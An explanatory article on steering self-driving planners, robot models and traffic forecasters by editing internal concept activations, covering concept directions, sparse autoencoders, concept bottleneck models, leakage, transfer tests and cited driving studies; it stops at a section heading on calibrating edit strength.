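# Steering driving and robot models by intervening on safety-related concepts, and how reliably it works

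## What it means to intervene on a concept

Concept-level steering changes a neural network's output by editing its internal values while it runs, without changing the weights, which are the numbers set during training. For example, a driving planner might turn a camera image into a path for the next five seconds. The network computes many intermediate numbers along the way, some of which rise when a pedestrian stands in the road. If an engineer raises those numbers and lets the network finish its calculation, the planned path has the car slow down, even though the image is unchanged.

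Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, made edits of this kind to a planner they had built. They used an image editor to paint pedestrians into recorded street scenes, kept the car's past motion and route the same, and noted which internal signals changed. Separately, they raised individual signals and recomputed the path. The two measurements agreed only moderately, and some signals that respond to a change in the image have no clean effect on braking. The edit above is therefore a simple case, useful for showing the mechanism.

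Developers want such edits as an alternative to the usual remedy for a misbehaving planner, which *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes as repeated rounds of data work and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses". An edit to the running network takes effect at once, and an engineer can remove it just as quickly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two familiar ways of adapting a language model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations the network computes as it runs. The difficulty is that an edit built from one set of scenes has to work in the different scenes the car later drives through.

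### Driving planners and robot models

Older self-driving software divides the work among modules. One detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and another plans a path around them. Engineers define what each module passes to the next, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, they can see that the pedestrian is missing from its list of objects. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images and vehicle state into a planned path, without producing such a list. Any information it has about pedestrians is somewhere in the numbers it computes between input and output.

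The planner of Gagvani and colleagues is a small example. It takes one front-facing camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route command (straight, left or right). It condenses these into 384 numbers, computes 50 candidate paths from them, estimates how far each would deviate from the path a human driver took, and selects the one with the lowest estimate.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the microwave". Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further to imitate recorded movements of expert-controlled robots. Many VLA models output "action tokens", which are rarely used vocabulary entries reassigned to stand for motor commands. The robot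 runs the model at every time step with a new image.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

action = H(F(input))

where F is the large network that condenses images, instruction and vehicle state into an internal representation, and H is the part that turns this representation into an action. The action may be a series of points for the car to pass through, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. The same form fits a planner without language. Concept edits take place inside F, or between F and H.

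### Activations and concept directions

The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, written h. It would be convenient if one entry in the list were the pedestrian number. Usually none is. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept can spread over many units. (Concept bottleneck models, which developers train to predict named concepts first and to compute the output from those, are the exception.)

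Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to concepts. An activation of 384 numbers is a point in a 384-dimensional space, and moving that point along a concept direction v makes the concept stronger or weaker. The idea that networks store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for edits to work, and they concede that this structure may vary between tasks, layers and models.

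The commonest recipe for finding a direction is a subtraction, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out under the name difference-in-means:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

To find a direction for pedestrians, an engineer runs frames with and without pedestrians through the planner, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the "without" average from the "with" average. The method comes from work on text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the term "steering vector" to a 2022 paper on GPT-2, an early language model. That paper first used the vectors to make the frozen model reproduce one exact sentence, then used a difference of averages to flip the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

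Another method trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and uses the direction that separates them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that a direction chosen this way can pick up noise and unrelated features of the data. They prefer a variant that fits the activations to the concept labels and is more robust to noise.

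### Three basic edits

The simplest edit adds the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α weakens the concept. All later layers then compute from h′ as they would from an unmodified activation. Because activations differ in size between layers, the same α can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

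Instead of pushing, an engineer can fix a value. If z is a list of feature strengths and zᵢ is the entry of interest, the edit is

zᵢ′ = c

with c = 0 to switch the feature off, or c equal to the feature's average over a dataset. Both count as ablation. The choice matters for a feature that is nearly always on. Setting it to zero may produce a combination that the later layers never met in training, while the average removes only the variation from scene to scene. Häon and colleagues use the same formula in the other direction, holding chosen units of a robot model at a high constant so that "fast" or "up" stays active throughout. For a direction in place of a single feature, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the equivalent of switching off, with v scaled to length one:

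h′ = h − (v·h)v

The product v·h measures how much of v the activation contains, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Replacement swaps in an activation from another input:

h′ = h*

where h* might come from the same street with a pedestrian on it. Researchers call this activation patching and use it mostly to find out which layer carries a piece of information. It needs no concept direction at all. Its weakness is that h* brings along everything else that differs between the two images, including shadows or a parked car that has vanished, so the pair has to match closely. In a language-model setting, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses replacement as a yardstick for addition. Its experiments patch in the activation from a correct prompt, add a steering vector in a separate run, and compare the two. A vector that changes the answer need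 not have recreated the state that a correct prompt produces.

### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of averages requires the engineer to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network, trained separately on stored activations, that rewrites each activation x (the h of the formulas above) as

x ≈ Dz

Here D is a table of learned directions, one column per feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises the squared difference between x and Dz, while a sparsity rule keeps most entries of z at zero. Gagvani and colleagues give their SAE 384 features and allow at most 24 to be nonzero for any one frame. Many SAEs have far more features than the activation has numbers, because researchers think a network stores more concepts than it has units and a larger set gives each concept its own feature.

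A person names a feature after it has been learned, by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. If those images all show pedestrians, the feature may equally represent crossings or something else the streets share. SAEs also need a lot of data, so Häon and colleagues, who had few robot recordings, worked with single units instead.

To edit feature i, Gagvani and colleagues use

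zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + αsᵢ)

where sᵢ scales the step to the feature's usual variation and the maximum keeps the value from going negative. They then multiply by D and hand the result to the rest of the planner. Raising one feature by an amount δ turns Dz into Dz + δdᵢ, with dᵢ the feature's column in D. Raising an SAE feature is thus the additive edit again with v = dᵢ, and *SteerAct* (2026), which steers robot models, treats SAE columns as candidate steering directions.

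An SAE reconstructs an activation only approximately, x ≈ Dz, leaving an error e = x − Dz. Inserting the SAE into the planner therefore passes x − e to the later layers instead of x, even when nobody edits anything. Even a small e can change the planned path if it lies along a direction that governs braking, though it has no effect if it lies along a direction the later layers ignore. Motzkus and Bernhard found that insertion alone shifted their planner's driving score, and they report scores for both the original planner and the planner with an unedited SAE. Comparing the edited planner with the unedited-SAE version isolates the effect of the edit, while comparing it with the original shows whether the whole procedure helps. An engineer can also avoid the problem by adding only the change to the original activation, x′ = x + D(z′ − z), which leaves x unchanged when z′ = z.

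### A worked example

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, p for a pedestrian ahead and s for slow traffic, and the planner computes a braking score from them:

b = 0.6p + 0.3s

An engineer wants a pedestrian direction and takes the difference of averages. In the available recordings, pedestrians appear mostly on shopping streets where traffic crawls. Frames with a pedestrian average p = 0.9 and s = 0.7, and frames without one average 0.1 on both. The subtraction gives

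v = (0.8, 0.6)

Nothing in the recipe shows that the 0.6 for slow traffic in v is a mistake. Adding v once, with α = 1, raises the braking score by 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66, of which 0.18 comes from slow traffic. A pure pedestrian direction of the same length, (1, 0), would add only 0.60, so the contaminated direction looks better on these streets.

Erogullari and colleagues discuss a real case of this entanglement in a collection of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. The learned directions for the two concepts are similar, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" can add a moustache. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate for one concept can absorb the contributions of others that occur alongside it. Motzkus and Bernhard describe a similar case in driving, where a "car ahead" feature also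 influences their planner's traffic-light score, presumably because cars bunch up at lights.

Now apply the same edit in a motorway queue. Pedestrians hardly ever appear on motorways, and the car is already crawling with everyone else. Say the later layers respond here as

b = 0.1p − 0.3s

The edit was built to make the car brake, but it now contributes 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, so the car brakes less. Even the pure direction (1, 0) would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.10, because the network gives pedestrians less weight in this context. The change of sign comes from the slow-traffic component of v.

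For small edits the general rule is

change in b ≈ α(g·v)

where g lists how sensitive the score is to each number in the activation. On the shopping street g is (0.6, 0.3), and in the queue it is (0.1, −0.3). The engineer fixes v once, but g depends on the input. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) states the same for language models: a fixed vector is reusable across contexts, yet its effect depends on the current activation and on the computation that follows.

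Cleaning the direction helps with only one of these faults. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the directions for different concepts towards right angles, which in the toy case would turn v into something close to (1, 0). This requires some frames with pedestrians but free-flowing traffic, or the reverse. If the two concepts always appeared together, the recipe would return the same v for both, and no later algebra could separate them. Even a clean direction is still a straight line, and Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering becomes unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour.

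### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is an edit's effect beyond the material used to build it, and some tests of transfer are much more demanding than others. The easiest uses new inputs. In the toy example, these are frames from the same shopping streets, which the engineer set aside when computing v. The edit passes by adding 0.66 again, so this test doesn't reveal the problem.

New tasks are harder. A "slow" direction built while a robot arm carries a toy to a plate might not slow the arm when it opens a drawer. With a new setting or dataset, the task stays the same but the surroundings change, as when a planner moves to another city or a robot moves from a simulated kitchen to a real one. The motorway queue is an example of this kind of change, and the toy edit fails there.

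A vector taken from one model usually cannot be reused in another. One network's activation may have 4,096 numbers and another's 3,584, and even where the lengths match, the same position may not have the same meaning. Raj builds the directions separately for each of four language models. A positive result of this kind shows that the method works on more than one model, but it doesn't show that a single edit would work across them.

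Ostermann and colleagues make a similar distinction between reliability, meaning stable behaviour under varied inputs from a similar domain, and generalisation to settings that were not present when the engineer built the method. A test of either property loses its value if the engineer keeps adjusting the edit after seeing the results. To guard against this, Raj's procedure requires the engineer to choose the layer and strength on separate data and fix both before the final test, with no second attempt after a failure.

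### Open loop, closed loop and random directions

Most driving datasets are recordings, so tests on them are open-loop, meaning that the edit can change the planned path but not the next frame, which comes from the human driver's original trip. If the edited path stops before a crossing, the recorded car still drives over it. Such a test can measure whether the plan brakes more, but not whether the car would have stopped in time, been hit from behind, or stayed stopped for too long.

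In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a real machine, the model's actions determine its next input, so the effects of an edit accumulate. An edit that adds 0.66 to the braking score at every step keeps adding it after the car has stopped, and a robot arm that an edit pushes upwards may clear the table edge and then hit a shelf. Gagvani and colleagues ran only open-loop tests, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

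"Closed loop" has a second use in this field. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) call steering "open loop" when α stays constant and "closed loop" when a controller adjusts α as the robot moves. These labels describe the edit rather than the test, so steering with a constant α can still go through a closed-loop test, and Babu and colleagues run such comparisons.

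Any large enough disturbance to a network may change its output, so a change in braking after an edit to the pedestrian concept is weak evidence that the concept caused it. The usual check is a random-direction control, which applies an edit of the same size along an arbitrary direction or feature. Häon and colleagues boost randomly chosen units. Raj adds a stricter control that shuffles the labels first, then runs the same procedure on the resulting meaningless groups. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random directions can also affect the output of some language models, so the sensible measure is how much larger the concept direction's effect is than theirs. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires that the direction for a rival concept push the output the opposite way.

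A direction contaminated by slow traffic can still easily beat a random one. Suppose the toy activation had 384 numbers and braking still depended on only two of them. A random direction of length one would then typically move the braking score by about 0.03, while v would move it by 0.66, about twenty times as much. Comparing v with a direction built from shuffled labels would not expose the contamination either, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both pedestrians and traffic. To find it, the engineer has to test the edit on scenes with only one of the two, such as an empty road with one person crossing or a traffic queue with nobody on foot.

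## Correcting named concepts in concept bottleneck models

The pedestrian direction in the toy planner went wrong because the engineer had to search for it in a network that nobody had trained to represent pedestrians separately from slow traffic. A concept bottleneck model avoids this search because the developer chooses the concepts before training and reserves one number for each. The network is then trained to put each concept's value in its reserved number, so nobody has to name features afterwards, as they would with an SAE.

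*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and showed how to edit the concepts. Its experiments are dated and concern x-rays and birds, but later driving models take their structure from this work.

### From input to concepts to output

The model consists of two parts in sequence:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part of a concept bottleneck model, g, turns an image x into a short list of predicted concept values ĉ. The second part, f, computes the output ŷ from that list alone. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for each wrong concept prediction. Labelling takes the most effort, since the training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the output.

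Koh and colleagues built concept bottleneck models for two tasks. The first task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black wing".

They compared three ways of training. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels, and the two parts meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

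output error + λ × (sum of concept errors)

With λ near zero this is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to be narrow. A very large λ approaches sequential training.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of test images, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24%.

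### Replacing a predicted value

Suppose a radiologist sees that the model has scored a scan artefact as a bone spur. She overwrites that one entry in ĉ with the right value, and f computes the grade again. This is the same operation as the edit zᵢ′ = c from the previous section, but she sets c to what is true of this particular image and leaves the grade to f, whereas an engineer steering a model picks c to produce the behaviour he wants.

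Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by copying true values from the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model performed best, as one would expect, because its f had learned from true values. One jointly trained model got slightly worse when they corrected it. They had trained that model with λ set to 0.01, which put so little weight on matching the labels that its concept values had drifted away from the concepts.

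The sequential and joint versions of the bird models raised a further difficulty because f takes raw scores that have not yet been converted to probabilities. A probability of exactly one corresponds to an infinite score, so there is no obvious number to enter for "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "true" and the 5th for "false". They call this ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why corrections helped these versions less.

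A correction also changes only the model's estimate. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its predicted grade more accurate, even though making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis. The edit fully takes effect only if f has no other source of information. If part of the image reaches the output without passing through the named concepts, it may carry its own version of the corrected concept, which the edit doesn't change.

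The same experiments bear on concept directions in ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the bird attributes from a standard model's activations, and it was wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. They note that even with an accurate classifier, an engineer wouldn't know how to change the activations so that only one concept changes.

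They also tested the models on new backgrounds. In training, they pasted each species onto its own kind of background, and in testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard model then misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models still misidentified 48–50%. This supports naming concepts in advance, since many species share a wing colour and it therefore appears on many backgrounds. However, no concepts were corrected in this comparison.

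### Which concept to correct

Naming the bird in a photograph is easier than checking all 112 of its attributes, so the order in which people correct concepts matters a good deal. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) needed 43 corrections per image to halve the error on the bird task when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts that had the most uncertain predictions.

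The rule behind the second figure is simple. For a yes-or-no concept with predicted probability ĉᵢ, the priority is

sᵢ = 1 / |ĉᵢ − 0.5|

so a concept at 0.52 comes before one at 0.9. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, a different rule did best. It computes the output twice for each concept, once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and gives priority to the concept whose correction would be expected to change the output most. With 112 concepts this takes 226 runs of f, which is still cheap next to an expert's time. The advantage over random choice was smaller on SkinCon than on the birds.

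On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the error of models trained sequentially or jointly, whichever rule Shin and colleagues used to choose the concepts. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the bird dataset but left about 29% of outputs wrong on SkinCon. The researchers suspect that the available concepts don't contain enough information to make the diagnosis. When they hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, 13% of outputs were still wrong after all possible corrections.

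Another failure came from the labels. When a bird's wing is out of view, researchers commonly enter 0 for "black wing". Shin and colleagues applied this practice to images on which the model already had every concept right, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern has black wings even when they are out of view, so entering 0 gives the model false information. Similarly, if a reviewer correcting a driving model entered "no pedestrian" because a parked van hid the pavement, the model would receive a definite value when the correct one is "unknown".

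Correcting a concept to its true value can make a model's prediction worse. To reduce noise in the labels, researchers often give all birds of a species the attributes that most of them have. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model trained on these labels identifies those few correctly only if it wrongly records their underparts as black, so a person who enters "white" pushes it towards the wrong species. Concept labels for road scenes would have the same weakness if annotators assigned them by type of scene rather than frame by frame.

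### Leakage

A concept list for a real task is rarely complete, as the SkinCon result suggests. Training still rewards the network for getting the output right, and the network can only do so through the concept values. In sequential and joint models, these values are scores with many decimal places, which can encode information missing from the list. When concept values carry information about the output beyond the concepts they stand for, this is called leakage.

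A hypothetical planner has a concept "pedestrian ahead" but no concept for distance. After joint training, a pedestrian ten metres away might score 0.95 and one sixty metres away 0.70. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but f has learned to brake hard at 0.95 and gently at 0.70. Now the model misses a distant pedestrian, and a reviewer corrects the score to 1. The correction is true, but it triggers an emergency stop because f responds as it would to a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

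*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In the extreme case, a single concept's value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

To measure leakage, they choose a factor N that is missing from the concept list. One classifier tries to guess N from the true concepts C, and another from the true concepts plus the model's internal values Z. The share of the uncertainty about N that the internal values remove is

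I(N; Z | C) / H(N)

which is zero if nothing leaks. For one image set with known factors, where the task was to name an object's shape, the figure was 35% in an ordinary network and 28% in a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck therefore held back surprisingly little. The accuracy figures for the same task are more striking still. The concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while a variant that passes on only hard yes-or-no values managed 24%. The listed concepts alone supported roughly one right answer in four, and nearly everything beyond that must have come through leakage.

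Almudévar and colleagues then corrected progressively more concepts. On two of their image sets, everyday objects and birds, correcting several concepts could raise the standard model's error, which they attribute to the corrections disturbing leaked information. Results on a third set, animal photographs, fit this explanation, since leakage was small in every model and all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

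Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective. For yes-or-no concepts it amounts to

γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the model's value for concept j and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the made-up planner, this would pull near and distant pedestrians towards the same value and erase the difference from which f had learned to judge distance. It also settles which number to write in when correcting a concept, so nobody needs the percentiles.

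Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on γ and on the concept list. In the shape task, a small γ cut leakage from 28% to 11% and accuracy from 99.9% to 93%. A large γ removed the leakage but left accuracy at 25%. In the bird task, a small γ did not reduce accuracy, and a large one reduced it by about four percentage points. On everyday photographs, even the largest γ only reduced leakage from 18.5% to 17.6%, so the method is far from eliminating leakage on varied images. Corrections worked best in the models with small and medium γ. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is no real loss, because it depended on information the model was not supposed to use. That is reasonable for a model whose purpose is to be interpretable. But a driving planner needs the distance to a pedestrian even if distance is not on the concept list, so it is probably better to add the missing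 concepts to the list.

### Reusing a correction on cases nobody corrected

Each of these corrections applies to only one image. If the model makes the same mistake on the next image, someone has to correct it again, which is unworkable in a moving car. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) built a memory that stores corrections and applies them to similar inputs. Their tests come closer than the others to measuring whether a concept edit transfers.

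When a person corrects an image, the system stores the correction together with e, the activation that the image produced just before the concept layer. For a new image with activation e′, it looks up the nearest stored mistake and applies the same correction if

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ t

Otherwise the model runs as usual. A larger threshold t applies each correction to more images, but also raises the risk that the correction doesn't fit them. Steinmann and colleagues choose the largest t that does not lower accuracy on the training data. They use independently trained models because correcting concepts is less reliable in jointly trained ones.

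They simulated the corrections from the dataset's labels and ran four tests. In the three tests that use digits, the concepts represent which digit the image shows and the output is "odd" or "even", so guessing would be right half the time. All figures are percentages of correct outputs.

| Test | No reuse | With reuse | Fine-tuned model | Only inputs that received a stored correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
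| Distorted copies of bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0 before, 88.7 after |
| Handwritten digits, with nines rare in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5 before, 93.7 after |
| Coloured digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 before, 85.9 after |
| House numbers, after training on handwritten digits | 51.0 | 57.3 | no figure | 39.9 before, 60.8 after |

The last column shows that, in the first three tests, the memory selected inputs that the model nearly always got wrong and corrected most of them. But it didn't act often. The gain was 84 points on the selected bird images and only 4 points overall, which means that about one image in twenty received a stored correction. The overall result also varied between the distorted versions, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the average gain on birds isn't very reliable.

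The bird test also involves the least demanding kind of transfer. Steinmann and colleagues corrected the model's concepts on the original test photographs, then reused those corrections on copies with altered colours, blur, blacked-out patches or noise. The bird and its pose stayed the same. A comparable driving test would correct a planner on a clip recorded at noon, then reuse the correction on the same clip with the brightness turned down.

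The digit tests are better evidence because the corrections had to work on digits in other images. The model saw almost no nines in training, so it tends to fail on nines in general, and a stored correction for one nine also works for others. Storing a quarter of the available corrections was enough to improve on the model without memory. In the bird tests, the benefit grew roughly in proportion to the number of stored corrections, because each one mostly helped with copies of the image it came from.

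The house numbers are a bigger change of setting for the model than for the edits, because the corrections also involved house numbers. Even so, accuracy on the corrected cases reached 61%, not far above guessing. When the setting changes this much, the activations that the memory compares are also less reliable.

Fine-tuning the model on the same data did better on the birds and much better on the coloured digits. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the memory needs no retraining, and that a developer can inspect a stored correction and delete it if it is wrong. In a driving model, if the correction "pedestrian ahead" were stored after the model missed a person at a crossing, reusing it at a similar-looking empty crossing would make that crossing appear occupied. A threshold chosen for average accuracy could occasionally allow this error without noticeably lowering the average.

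### Concept layers for driving

Bird identification suits this design because a few attributes nearly define a species. Traffic signs are similar, and *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept bottleneck to classify them. It describes German signs with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. For example, a roadwork sign is white and triangular and shows a construction symbol.

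They focus on the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, which road-vehicle standards such as ISO 26262 require. In their example, recognising a roadwork sign prompts the car to hand control back to the driver. With an ordinary classifier, the specification of that sign is little more than a set of labelled pictures. Concepts let the developer write down the properties that define the sign and then check whether the model's answer depends on them. They also convert the concept scores to yes or no before training the second part of the model, so that it can't use the decimals. They use the concepts to specify and check the classifier, not to steer it.

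*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that predicts a car's steering angle and its distance to the vehicle in front. Its concept layer consists of 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". The language model GPT-3.5 wrote some of them, and others were adapted from a driving dataset. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, scores how well each camera frame matches each description. A second network predicts the steering angle and distance from the sequence of scores.

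On highway recordings, the average error for following distance was 0.97 metres, worse than the 0.28 metres of an earlier specialised model but better than several black-box alternatives. Using 100 randomly selected descriptions reduced the error to 0.22 metres. To check the explanations, three crowdworkers judged the top three concepts for each of 50 clips per dataset. By majority vote, at least one of the three concepts was right in 90% of the highway clips and 94% of the city clips. Individual workers judged all three concepts right only about a fifth of the time.

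Echterhoff and colleagues use the concepts only for explanation. They report, for example, that long gaps go with "at night" and short ones with "cars in the front lane". They did not raise the "at night" score to see whether the predicted gap would grow, and they mention such interventions as future work. Two features of the design would make the result of such a test hard to interpret. The second network also receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and following distance, so information can bypass the concepts, a problem Koh and colleagues warn about. The 643 concept scores also outnumber the 512 values in the CLIP image features that the study uses for comparison, so the layer need not discard much of the picture and is a bottleneck mainly in the sense that each score has a text label.

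*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower concept layer. Its model predicts which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make, such as a left turn or a lane change, from video of the road and of where the driver is looking. Annotators labelled 1,568 clips with reasons for the manoeuvres to create the DAAD-X dataset. The concept layer consists of the 17 reasons that describe the road scene, such as "vehicle ahead slows down", and the model computes its prediction from these 17 values alone.

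Of the versions that also merge related image regions across frames, the best at predicting manoeuvres got 73% of them right, against 75% for the same network without a concept layer. Its accuracy on the reasons was only 28%, which suggests leakage. Lowering λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training, to 0.1 gave further evidence of this, as the model still predicted 74% of the manoeuvres correctly, but its accuracy on the reasons was under 6%. The 17 numbers in the concept layer evidently carried the information needed to recognise a manoeuvre, but were poor measures of the concepts they were named after.

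Karuppasamy and colleagues present the concept values as explanations, and the main paper reports no test in which they change one to alter the predicted manoeuvre. Koh and colleagues expect an intervention to give meaningful results only where the model predicts the concepts accurately, which may be difficult here because some concepts have very few examples. "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurs with a right turn only twice in the dataset. The model also predicts what a person will do rather than controlling the car, so even a successful edit would change only the prediction.

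### The Concept-Wrapper Network on a real car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), by researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the researchers insert it into the middle of an existing planner. It converts the planner's internal representation into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the driving worse. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), reports that driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

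In one incident on the road, the test car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Seeing this concept helped the team understand the fault and eventually resolve it.

Removing the cone changed the street scene. A direct test of the concept would have set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checked whether the car drove on. Neither MIT News nor Tomov reports such an edit, and both present CW-Net as a way to explain the planner. By their description, the edit should be possible because the final stage acts on the concepts, which is also why they call the explanations causally faithful. That rules out an explanation made up after the decision, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because a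 planner can depend entirely on a concept value that carries information beyond what its label describes.

In another case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency system braked. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The safety driver had taken the stop as a sign that the planner had noticed the cyclist, until the concept display indicated otherwise. With this understanding, the driver could slow down or take over earlier in similar situations. Editing "close to cyclist" and watching only whether the car stopped would have been a poor test here, since the emergency system stops it either way.

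The driver study measured how well people could predict the car's behaviour. On a private track, the explanations helped the safety driver anticipate what the car would do in surprising situations. Larger online studies, which used non-experts and recorded driving from Las Vegas, gave similar results. These results concern people's understanding of the planner, which a display can improve without letting anyone control the car.

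Tomov says that the team collected data at two sites, the private track and public roads around Las Vegas. Neither account gives accuracy figures for individual concepts. Neither compares the concepts' accuracy at the two sites, though an engineer would want that comparison before carrying an edit from one to the other. In a prepublication version of the work, "approaching stopped vehicle" had a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.89 on one dataset, meaning that it caught 89% of the real cases but four out of five of its alarms were false. The data changed before the *Nature* paper, so the published network may do better or worse. An engineer who switched the concept off to stop the car braking for nothing would also lose the one alarm in five that correctly detected a stopped vehicle.

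## Changing the speed concept in traffic forecasts

Most traffic models have no number reserved for any concept, so an engineer who wants to edit a concept has to find its direction after training. Taş and Wagner (2024) found the direction for speed in *Words in Motion*. They knew of no earlier robotics work that had examined the inner workings of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

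Their models forecast where other road users will go, as the prediction module does in older self-driving software, and a separate planner chooses the car's own path. The models take as input each road user's recent positions, headings, speeds and accelerations, along with a lane map and the state of the traffic lights, rather than camera images. For each road user, they output six possible future paths and a confidence for each. On the Waymo Open Motion dataset, they receive 1.1 seconds of past motion and forecast the next eight seconds.

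Speed is an easy concept to start with because the model receives it as an input and has to predict distances that depend on it. Lowering the forecast speed of other vehicles can be dangerous. If the forecast shows an oncoming car at half its real speed, the planner may pull out in front of it.

### Building the speed vector

Taş and Wagner first sort recorded motions by speed: below 25 km/h is low, 25 to 50 km/h is moderate, and anything faster is high. They run the recordings through the forecaster and store an activation of 128 numbers for each road user. It comes from the last of three modules that process past motion, at the most recent time step. They then pair fast examples with slow ones and subtract:

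d = h(fast) − h(slow)

Averaging these differences would give the difference-in-means vector. Taş and Wagner instead use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. Wagner (2026), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the work, writes this step as

v = the vector of length one that maximises vᵀ cov(D) v

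where D contains all the differences and cov(D) is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together.

In the refined version, an SAE encodes the fast and slow activations before they are subtracted. PCA then runs on the differences in feature strengths, and the SAE's decoder turns the result back into a vector of 128 numbers. Taş and Wagner tried SAEs with 16 to 512 features and got the best results with 128, which is only as many features as the activation has dimensions.

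The SAE is used only to build the vector, not when the forecaster runs, which avoids the reconstruction error that Motzkus and Bernhard had to account for in their planner. The edit is the usual addition, with the strength written τ instead of α. Taş and Wagner add the same vector at all 11 past time steps, although they built it from the last one. The edit increases the time per forecast from 50.2 to 51.1 milliseconds.

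### Calibrating the strength

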